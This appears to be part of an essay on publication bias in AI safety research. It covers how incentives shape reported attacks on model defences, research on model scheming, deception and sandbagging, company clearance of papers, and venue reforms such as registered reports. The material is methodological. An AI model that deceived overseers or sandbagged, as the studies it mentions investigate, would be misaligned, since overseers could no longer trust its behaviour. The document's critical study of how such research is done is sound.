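Measuring publication bias in AI safety directly would require something like the TESS archive. A funder or training programme could list every project it had supported, record how each turned out and check which ones led to a paper or public post. The arguments about machine learning and the count of company papers can't replace such a study. Publication bias is common in other fields, so it is reasonable to expect it in AI safety, but not to assume that it is as large as in psychology.

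### Defenders, attackers and those who fail

The incentives for each group are easier to describe than their effects. Consider a team with a new defence that has a 20% chance of being robust. If the team tests it with a strong attack ($w = 0.95$), the chance that the defence survives is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 24\%.$$

Choosing a weak attack ($w = 0.3$) triples the team's chance of a publishable success, to 76%, and saves weeks of work. But readers learn far less when a defence survives a weak attack than when it survives a strong one.

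A team can end up relying on a weak attack without choosing it cynically, because it naturally keeps working on a defence while attacks succeed and stops when they fail. Suppose the team revises a worthless defence after each break, and the evaluation has an independent 20% chance of missing the weakness in each version. The chance that at least one of the first five versions passes is 67%. A single persistent team can therefore reproduce the problem of the twenty teams, and its paper will probably describe only the final version.

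In most of machine learning, a bug tends to make a researcher's own method look bad, so the researcher has good reason to find it, but in a paper on a defence, a bug in the attack makes the defence look good. Zimmermann's team found such a bug, which let part of a defended network keep changing during the attack. The original researchers may have just overlooked it, but their result gave them no reason to look for it. In interviews for *REAL ML*, some researchers also said they feared that reviewers would punish them for admitting limits.

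Researchers who publish attacks have the opposite interest. They gain from a high success rate, and can raise it by allowing more attempts or using a lenient judge. In one comparison, for example, Generation Exploitation got 392 responses per goal and its rival got only one. Researchers can also choose to test defences they expect to break. But an attack's success is harder to exaggerate than a defence's strength, because an expert can check a single harmful answer without relying on the reported success rate.

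A researcher who fails to break a defence has little to publish. Reviewers can reasonably be unimpressed, since a failed attack without a positive control is weak evidence. But the researcher has little reason to spend more time on a positive control, so the attempt goes unreported. This also hurts the team that built the defence, because a serious attack that failed would have been some of the best evidence in its favour.

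Companies can also benefit commercially from particular results, though this does not make the results false. A company that sells a filter benefits if the filter resists attacks, and a company that sells security testing benefits if readers conclude that they need more testing.

The record of broken defences is a poor test of this argument about incentives. The thirteen evaluations that Zimmermann's team examined all made defences look too strong, as those incentives would lead us to expect. But all thirteen defences were breakable, so none of the evaluations could have made a defence look too weak.

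### The pull towards alarming findings

When AI safety researchers study whether models behave dangerously, rather than whether a defence works, the striking result is often that a model does something alarming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals and relied too heavily on anecdotes.

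A passage quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains why Summerfield's team fear a repetition. Most AI safety researchers are worried about powerful AI, which may lead them to read too much into signs of a model going "rogue". A small, close-knit group also writes most of the papers, and many of its members already expect very powerful AI soon, which creates a risk of groupthink. According to a Vox reporter quoted in the same article, Summerfield and colleagues want more rigorous research because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

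This pull can combine with the usual preference for methods that work. Suppose one team reports that a model deceives its users, and another builds a detector that flags the model. Both have interesting papers. If the model was only playing a role, as Smith's team at Google DeepMind suspect of some models in the MASK benchmark, the first paper is wrong and the detector's high score is misleading. A team that looked for deception and found none, or whose detector flagged nothing, would have had more trouble getting attention.

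Summerfield and colleagues argue from an analogy and from the likely effects of people's motives. Their argument gives readers a reason to examine a claim about scheming closely, but it can't show that the claim is false. A worried researcher may also be the first to notice a real problem. Researchers can settle a particular case by running the controls that an unworried colleague would ask for. For example, when Cooney's team asked models about sandbagging, they put the same questions to an ordinary model.

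Researchers have good reason to publish early and uncertain signs of danger, because missing a real danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm. This may also be a reason to act on those signs, but it doesn't justify describing them as stronger evidence than they are.

Some incentives in the field discourage alarming results. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 company papers, of which three were about power-seeking and one was about models deliberately built to misbehave. The count ended a year before *Lessons from a Chimp* appeared, so it is weak evidence about more recent work. But AI companies have obvious reasons to be careful about publishing frightening results about their own products, and former employees have described how this caution works.

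### Fast posts and company clearance

Many AI safety researchers put their papers online or post their findings on forums such as LessWrong without waiting for peer review, because it is slow. Other machine learning researchers do much the same. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the important conference papers on social media already, and that researchers have less reason to publish formally if their influence depends on how many people like a post.

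Informal publication could reduce publication bias. Researchers never wrote up most of the null results in TESS, and a forum post takes much less work than a paper. Google DeepMind's team reported its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in a post. A post can also attract expert criticism within hours.

An author who skips peer review doesn't have to answer a reviewer who asks for a stronger attack. Readers comment on whatever interests them, so a dull null result may receive no scrutiny. The same small community may also end up writing, reading and judging most of the work. An article in Transformer makes this criticism at length, and discloses that the publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety research.

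A researcher at an AI company may need permission before publishing anything. A former OpenAI employee, who asked not to be named, described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. He said most of their comments concerned how the work would look rather than whether it was right. He added that people hesitate to start a project if they expect the company to block its publication. These researchers may therefore abandon a question before they have any results, unlike those in TESS, who abandoned results they had already seen.

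*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, collects accounts from several companies. Its author is confident that leading developers keep some safety research private but much less sure why. The accounts of OpenAI differ. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of its work on safety systems goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, although he thought he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported resistance to work that drew attention to such risks.

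A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. If such a rule were common, weaknesses would mostly become public alongside a claim to have fixed them. The second paper on Anthropic's filters fits this pattern, as it describes weaknesses in the earlier filters and presents new filters. But researchers would normally write about an improvement this way, so the paper isn't evidence that Anthropic has such a rule.

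The post also cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival systems. Two Anthropic researchers described their employer more favourably, telling the post's author that researchers there are largely free to publish but weigh the value of doing so against the effort. These few personal accounts, some anonymous and some from current employees, are evidence that companies select what to publish, but they can't establish how much the companies leave unpublished.

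Developers who test their own safeguards may have commercial reasons to withhold their findings. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company may want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or may hold back a technique until new regulations make it more valuable. It may also avoid publishing an effective safeguard that costs too much to use, because people would ask why the company wasn't using it. These motives are speculative for AI companies, but interviewees in a 2025 study of self-driving cars described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage that their companies preferred not to share.

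Some results go unpublished for more ordinary reasons. Writing a paper takes time that a safety team may need for the next product release, and some useful engineering work isn't novel enough to publish. Delaney and colleagues note that work on understanding models is fairly safe to publish, whereas some work on robustness could teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard. The most security-sensitive results are therefore often also the ones that would embarrass the company.

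Outsiders usually can't tell whether a decision to withhold results for security is justified or merely convenient. Security is a strong reason to withhold the text of a successful attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that it succeeded or how much effort it took. Companies sometimes disclose bad news about their own safeguards. In 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that outside experts had got past a filter that participants in its bounty programme had failed to beat.

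### Research assistants that read mostly successes

Language models now help researchers search the literature, propose ideas and run experiments. Two papers in 2026 argued that these assistants will make publication bias worse.

Lee argues that a language model trained mainly on published papers learns from a record in which most experiments succeed. One analysis of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines found that the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Experienced scientists also learn from unpublished failures, both their own and those they hear about from colleagues. A language model mostly lacks this information, so Lee thinks it may overestimate the chance that an idea will work.

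Peer review may suffer as well. Lee cites an estimate by Pangram Labs that language models wrote 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference. Lee suggests that a model that has seen few examples of failure may be worse at recognising a flawed success. This is a hypothesis, and Lee says the paper contains no empirical validation. Lee proposes a test in which language models would estimate the chances of success for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, using only what was known at the start. If Lee is right, the models will be too confident about the trials that failed. There is some early evidence that recorded failures can help, as researchers improved a model's predictions by adding failed chemical reactions to its training data.

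*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes a measure of this distortion called the "null result gap", $\Delta$, which is the share of published hypotheses presented as successes minus the share that are true or hold up when the work is repeated. Chauhan's rough estimate for psychology is 0.56, with 92% of hypotheses presented as successes and 36% holding up. For the hundred teams with a mixture of good and bad defences, all 36 papers report success and 20 are right, so the gap is 0.44. For the twenty teams with the worthless filter, it is 1.

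Despite its name, the null result gap can reflect false positive findings as well as missing null results. A literature that included every null result could still have a large gap if many of its positive findings were false.

Chauhan then argues that an automated research system would widen the gap in three stages. It would retrieve mostly positive papers, summarise them too confidently, and use an automated judge biased towards confident claims. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2. In the abstract, Chauhan presents their product, about 2.18, as the factor by which such a system amplifies the distortion.

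That number shouldn't be taken as a finding, because Chauhan chose the multipliers after reading related studies and did not measure them in a working system. The paper also defines its amplification index inconsistently, first as the product of the three multipliers and later as that product times $\Delta$. The second definition gives 1.22 for psychology, which can't be the size of an actual gap because a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Chauhan says the index is not a probability and that only the qualitative claim is robust.

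There is better evidence for one of the stages, the summarising of papers by language models. Chauhan cites a 2025 study in which language models' summaries of scientific papers overgeneralised the claims in 26–73% of cases, and were nearly five times as likely to do so as human summaries. Such summaries could easily drop the conditions under which a result held. If a paper reports that a filter withstood English-language attacks by people who couldn't see its scores, an assistant may report only that the filter withstood attacks.

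Automated experiments could also greatly increase the number of attempts that nobody reports. Suppose a program tests 1,000 variants of a worthless filter with an evaluation that misses a weakness only 1% of the time. If the misses are independent, about ten variants will pass. The twenty teams produced only four false successes, even though their evaluation was much worse. A researcher who sees one promising variant may not know how many the program tried.

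This arithmetic doesn't show that the problem already occurs in AI safety. Automation could also make the problem easier to correct, because a program can easily log every attempt, whereas a person who abandons a project often leaves no record. A paper that reported "10 of 1,000 variants passed" would give readers the number they need to interpret the four papers on the worthless filter.

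## Venue rules meant to improve reporting

Of the twenty teams that tested the worthless filter, sixteen broke it and published nothing. Conferences and journals can't force anyone to write a paper, but they can change which results reviewers accept, and they can promise to publish a study before its results are known. Several have recently tried one of these approaches.

### The "Negative Results" type at NeurIPS

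NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track papers in 2025 (24.52%), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). For the next conference, NeurIPS (2026) asked authors to choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret the criteria according to the type, and nobody can change a paper's type after submission.

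In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) gives these criteria for Negative Results:

- The authors must support the result with deeper analysis, such as careful experiments guided by theory, or proofs. It isn't enough that an experiment failed to turn out as hoped.
- The result must change how researchers approach an important question.
- It must be surprising, in the sense that it contradicts something many people believe.
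- The authors don't have to offer a fix.

The new type addresses a habit that Karl and colleagues described, in which reviewers use performance as a substitute for significance. A paper showing that a popular method fails no longer has to outperform anything. It also doesn't have to propose a fix, which helps researchers who have found a problem but no solution.

The two example papers that NeurIPS gives set a high standard. In one, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score can't generally satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. In the other, Zhang and colleagues showed that the usual explanations of why older models work on new data don't explain why neural networks do. Most useful negative results are much smaller than these. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders would be a borderline case, because they surprised many people who had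 invested in the tool, but the team couldn't say which of several explanations was right.

A careful failed attack on a defence that people already consider strong probably wouldn't qualify, because it confirms what most people believed and so fails the test of surprise. Yet the result can still be useful. For example, a reader might initially give a filter an 80% chance of being robust. If experts then attack it for six months without success, and their attacks had a 95% chance of finding a weakness if there was one, the reader should raise that estimate to about 98.8%. The chance of a hidden weakness falls from 20% to about 1.2%, which matters a great deal to a company that relies on the filter.

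A failed attack on a defence that everyone considers weak would pass that test, but it is much more likely to mislead, because most such failures would come from attacks that missed a weakness. The demand for deeper analysis should catch some of these cases, provided reviewers ask for a positive control.

The experts could submit their failed attack as a General paper instead, since NeurIPS counts new insights from evaluating existing methods as original work. They would have to choose that category before submitting, and reviewers would still ask how much impact the result has.

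NeurIPS does not appear to have published submission or acceptance figures by type. Submission figures would be especially informative, because most of the unpublished null results in Franco and colleagues' study were never submitted. If very few authors chose Negative Results, a normal acceptance rate would be weak evidence that the new type had encouraged people to write up their failures.

Workshops have long offered an easier way to publish negative results. Computer vision researchers held one on the subject in 2017, and later series include "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" in machine learning and "Insights from Negative Results in NLP". A workshop paper takes less work and doesn't have to change how a field thinks, but it also counts for less in a researcher's career, so it adds little reward for reporting a failure.

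### Re-testing published claims

NeurIPS has an Evaluations & Datasets track that suits claims about methods. NeurIPS (2026) describes evaluation in the call for papers as "an object of scientific study in its own right". One contribution type covers audits and stress tests of existing evaluations, so *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a study of unreliable judges, would fit well. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in the track's guidelines that negative results are valuable when rigorously supported, and doesn't require the results to be surprising.

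The track is less suitable for a mechanism claim. It covers red teaming, but reviewers of red-teaming papers look for a new evaluation method or new insights into the limits of human judgement. A team that used standard methods and failed to break a filter would have neither.

Researchers who repeat other people's experiments can't claim novelty. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which Joelle Pineau started at the ICLR conference in 2018, gives them somewhere to publish. It became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) says that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations if the researchers clearly document what they tried and found.

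NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) is open only to papers that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has already accepted. The MLRC committee then checks only that each paper suits the track. Authors present their papers at NeurIPS, but the papers don't appear in its proceedings. Each paper must also re-test work published at a leading machine learning conference or journal since 2025. This excludes RepNoise (2024) and any defence that a company has described only in a preprint or on its website.

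A successful reproduction can also be falsely reassuring. A team could repeat the original fixed attacks on MetaSecAlign and correctly report that they still rarely succeed, although Nasr and colleagues have broken the defence with adapted attacks. MLRC does invite papers that extend a claim to new settings, which matter most for a defence.

The software engineering conference EASE has a track for reproducibility and negative results, but under its *Call for Papers*, merely reproducing earlier results is not sufficient. If venues publish only the re-tests that fail or add something new, readers can't tell how many other results were re-tested and confirmed.

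In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They argued that conferences inevitably accept some misleading or incorrect papers and have no established way to correct them. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) is the nearest existing equivalent, but a critic who finds a flaw in an argument or a statistical analysis may have nothing to reproduce. The proposed track would give that critic a respected place to publish.

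A track devoted to refutations wouldn't help a team that tries to refute a paper and fails. It could even make broken defences dominate the published record more, unless it also accepted serious attempts that failed.

### Supported claims and required limitations

TMLR has a simpler test than NeurIPS. Reviewers decide whether clear and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They aren't supposed to reject a sound paper because they doubt its impact.

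This rule suits a careful failed attack better than the other acceptance rules discussed here. A claim that nobody can break a detector would fail the test, but a claim that specific attackers failed in 20 campaigns and beat a weakened version in 19 of 20 could pass. The rule also gives authors a reason to state boundary conditions, since they can often satisfy a doubtful reviewer by narrowing the claim. Authors may still aim for a more striking result to get the prestige of a NeurIPS paper, though NeurIPS (2026) reduces the difference in prestige a little by letting some authors present journal papers at the conference, including 64 TMLR papers in 2026.

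But TMLR's reviewers can judge only the papers they receive. They could accept all four papers on the worthless filter if their authors claimed only that their own attacks had failed, and the sixteen successful attacks would still be missing.

Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) deal with limits more directly by requiring a section headed "Limitations". The section doesn't count towards the page limit, and a paper without one can be rejected before review. The organisers also ask reviewers not to punish authors for honesty. These rules address two of the researchers' complaints in the *REAL ML* interviews, about lack of space and fear of rejection.

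An editor can easily check that a paper has a limitations section, but not that the section includes the limit readers most need to know. A sentence like "Our results may not hold for other models" would meet the requirement and tell readers almost nothing. The section also comes at the end of the paper, so authors can call a detector robust in the abstract and mention ten pages later that they tested it on a single model.

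### An abstract written by a reviewer

The Alignment Journal, a new donor-funded journal for research on aligning AI with human values, tries to fix the placement problem by requiring authors to present caveats as prominently as their seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary. Under this rule, the first paper on Anthropic's filters would probably have had to mention the prototype's high refusal rate in its abstract. Editors and authors may disagree about how serious a caveat is, but they would have to discuss it.

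The journal also publishes a second abstract, written by a reviewer. In its plans, the Alignment Journal describes the process roughly as follows:

1. After the review discussion, the editor asks one reviewer to write the abstract, for extra pay. The reviewer can use material from the other reviewers and the authors.
2. The reviewer summarises the paper and adds its strengths, weaknesses and caveats, its relation to earlier work and the readers it would suit. In a trial, the suggested length was 150 to 500 words.
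3. The reviewer avoids an overall verdict. Instead of calling an experiment weak, for example, the reviewer explains what is wrong with it.
4. The authors can ask for changes. They don't have to endorse the final text, but if they can't accept it, they can withdraw the paper.
5. The journal publishes both abstracts, and the reviewers may sign theirs.

The editors tried this for the proceedings of a 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, and found very little conflict between authors and reviewers. One paper presented a mathematical model of how AI systems gain general abilities as they grow. Its authors wrote in the abstract that these abilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale". The reviewer, Rif Saurous, reported the same finding but added that nothing in the model learns and that it is unclear which parameter values are realistic. A reader who saw only the authors' abstract could easily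 have mistaken the finding for an observation about real systems.

Three accepted papers, chosen by the editors as examples, can't show how well the method works in general. If a reviewer's abstract is damaging, authors can also withdraw the paper and take it elsewhere without the abstract. The journal lists papers under review on its website, so outsiders may notice that one has disappeared, but they won't learn why. Reviewers also can't warn readers about unreported attacks they don't know about.

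The journal welcomes negative results, including impossibility proofs, refutations of published work and failed attempts at formalisation whose authors can explain the failure, but it declines attack and defence results that don't engage with theory. A paper's main claim must have significance that "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The journal would therefore reject without review a paper on six months of failed attacks on one company's filter, unless the authors drew a more general conclusion, such as a limit on what any such test could establish.

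That is a reasonable scope for a journal about scientific foundations, but it excludes much of the evidence that developers need when they choose a defence. The journal opened to all authors in October 2026, as planned, and MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October. They now call the reviewer's text a "review summary". The journal's website then listed four papers under review, of which three were mainly theoretical and one surveyed the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. It is too early to tell whether the journal's rules change how people report their work.

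### Accepting a study before its results exist

Even a reviewer who tries to be fair will find it hard to ignore a disappointing result. Registered reports avoid the problem in five steps:

1. The researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis.
2. Reviewers assess the plan and can ask for changes while these can still improve the study.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers carry out the plan properly.
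4. The researchers run the study. They report any departures from the plan and label any analysis they added later.
5. Reviewers check that the researchers did what they promised and that the conclusions follow. They can't reject the paper because the result is dull.

*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) proposes a shorter version for machine learning. Reviewers would assess a hypothesis and experimental design, and the researchers would then run the experiments and publish regardless of the results. The proposal is meant to discourage HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, in which researchers find a pattern and then write as though they had predicted it. The paper describes a common practice in which graduate students adjust a model by trial and error until it beats the previous best, and then invent an explanation.

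Under results-blind review, researchers have less reason to abandon a null result, because they know it won't prevent publication, and they can't quietly replace the planned analysis with a more flattering one. If a journal had accepted plans from all twenty teams, readers would have seen sixteen breaks alongside the four failed attacks. These two effects may help explain why registered reports in psychology contain fewer positive results than ordinary papers.

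Machine learning researchers have held workshops where reviewers judged proposals before the main experiments were run, including one on computer vision in 2019 and others at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. The workshops showed that this process is feasible on a small scale. They did not randomly assign authors to this format or the usual one, so they can't show whether it made the resulting papers more accurate.

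### Can anyone plan an adaptive attack?

Much safety research is exploratory, and researchers often notice odd behaviour before they know what to test. An adaptive attack is even harder to plan, because the attackers choose each step based on how the last one failed. A team that had to list its attacks in advance would be running a fixed test, which makes weak defences look strong.

But the team doesn't have to list its attacks. Chess players can't plan every move before a match, yet they agree in advance on the number of games, the time limits and what counts as a win. For the imaginary deception detector, a plan could contain the following:

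- **Budget:** 20 campaigns, each with two experienced attackers and 40 hours of work. The attackers know the detector's design and may try anything within the threat model.
- **Stopping rule:** A campaign ends at the first confirmed success or when the time runs out. The researchers run all 20 campaigns, however the early ones turn out.
- **Success criterion:** An attack succeeds if the model makes a false report and the detector doesn't flag it. The researchers check each report against a log of the model's actions.
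- **Positive control:** Attackers of similar skill get the same budget against a weakened detector. If they beat it in fewer than 15 of 20 campaigns, the researchers will draw no conclusion about robustness.

The stopping rule matters because a team that likes its early results may be tempted to stop testing. If each attack campaign has an independent 10% chance of beating the detector, there is a 59% chance that five campaigns all fail, but only a 12% chance that twenty do. An honest paper would report that only five campaigns were run, but readers might still remember only that every attack failed.

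The reply therefore works well for tests of a finished mechanism. It is weaker for early exploration, where researchers may not yet know what would count as success. They can explore first and then register a plan for a new test of what they found. One paper can also contain both planned and later analyses, as Hong and colleagues' report on their laboratory trial did.

A plan is most valuable when an attack fails, because readers then have to trust that the attackers tried hard and didn't stop early. It is also useful when researchers want to claim how often a kind of attack succeeds. A confirmed successful attack hardly needs one, even if somebody found it by accident.

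A company may update its filter while reviewers are discussing the plan, so the authors would have to specify which version they will test or agree to test whichever is current. Publishing the plan could also help the defenders prepare, so the journal could keep it private until the test is over, with a dated copy to show that nobody changed it.

### A registry of safety experiments

Researchers could register a plan without asking a journal to review it. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, considers a registry linked to a venue that would guarantee publication. The registry could save people from repeating failed projects, and automated research systems might one day learn from a more complete record than the published literature.

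The post also lists serious drawbacks. A failed project is poor evidence if its authors did the work badly, so competent people would have to check the entries, and they may have better uses for their time. Companies would keep some experiments private. Researchers who registered a plan and then found something dangerous might feel bound to publish it, and withholding the results could itself reveal something about them. The post concludes that a registry's drawbacks seem to outweigh its benefits, and instead suggests public encouragement from well-known researchers or small grants for writing up negative results.

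That conclusion seems right for a registry with a journal attached, but too pessimistic about a bare list. A list of who tested which mechanism, when they started and what happened would give readers a better idea of how many attempts lie behind a published success, even if the list were incomplete. If each team that tested the worthless filter had an independent 10% chance of using the list, there would be about an 81% chance that at least one of the sixteen breaks appeared on it.

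Teams should make the entry before they start, because those that break a filter and move on are unlikely to come back and record it. Readers who found an entry with no result would at least know whom to ask. For security, the list could omit how an attack worked and withhold the mechanism's name until its developer had a fix. The list would still miss most of companies' private work unless they agreed to take part.

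### Which results each rule helps

The table lists failed attacks separately from other null results. A refutation means that someone has shown a published claim to be wrong.

| Rule or venue | Robustness failure | Failed attack | Null result | Refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Negative Results | Yes, if surprising and well analysed | Rarely | Yes, if surprising and well analysed | Yes, if many people believed the claim |
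| NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets | Mainly if it reveals a flaw in an evaluation | A little | Yes, if it concerns evaluation or data | Yes, for claims about evaluations |
| MLRC | Yes, in a re-test of recent work | Yes, in a re-test of recent work | Yes, in a re-test of recent work | Yes, for recent work |
| "Refutations and Critiques" track (proposed) | Yes, if it contradicts a paper | No | Only if it contradicts a paper | Yes |
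| TMLR's acceptance test | Yes | Yes, with a bounded claim | Yes, with a bounded claim | Yes |
| ACL limitations section | Helps authors disclose it | Helps authors state its limits | Helps authors state its limits | No |
| Alignment Journal | Only with a theoretical contribution | Only with a theoretical contribution | Yes, if it offers general insight | Yes, if it offers general insight |
| Negative-results workshops | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
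| Registered reports | A little | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a planned re-test |
| Registry | Yes, if teams record it | Yes | Yes | A little |

Failed attacks have the fewest venues that both want and reward them. A team could combine two of the rules by registering its budget and stopping rule before the attack, then submitting the paper to TMLR. This needs no new institution, but TMLR's reviewers would see the plan only after the attack was over, too late to ask for a stronger attack.

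Registered reports avoid that problem but require a second round of review, and reviewers are already scarce. Gencoglu and colleagues gave this as the main reason their proposal wouldn't suit every paper, and the shortage has become severe. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for ACL conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record, according to its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). From October 2026, it will review only as many papers as its reviewers can handle. Authors must supply a qualified reviewer or chair for each submission, or enter a lottery for the remaining places.

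The Alignment Journal hopes to attract reviewers by paying them, and considers an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable. At that rate, reviewing the 17,000 ACL submissions would cost about $51 million.

The cap on ACL submissions may also work against null results. A researcher who can supply one reviewer and has two papers to submit will probably choose the one with the positive result. A student who has spent a year finding that a detector doesn't work, and who has no qualified co-author, will need a place in the lottery to submit the paper.
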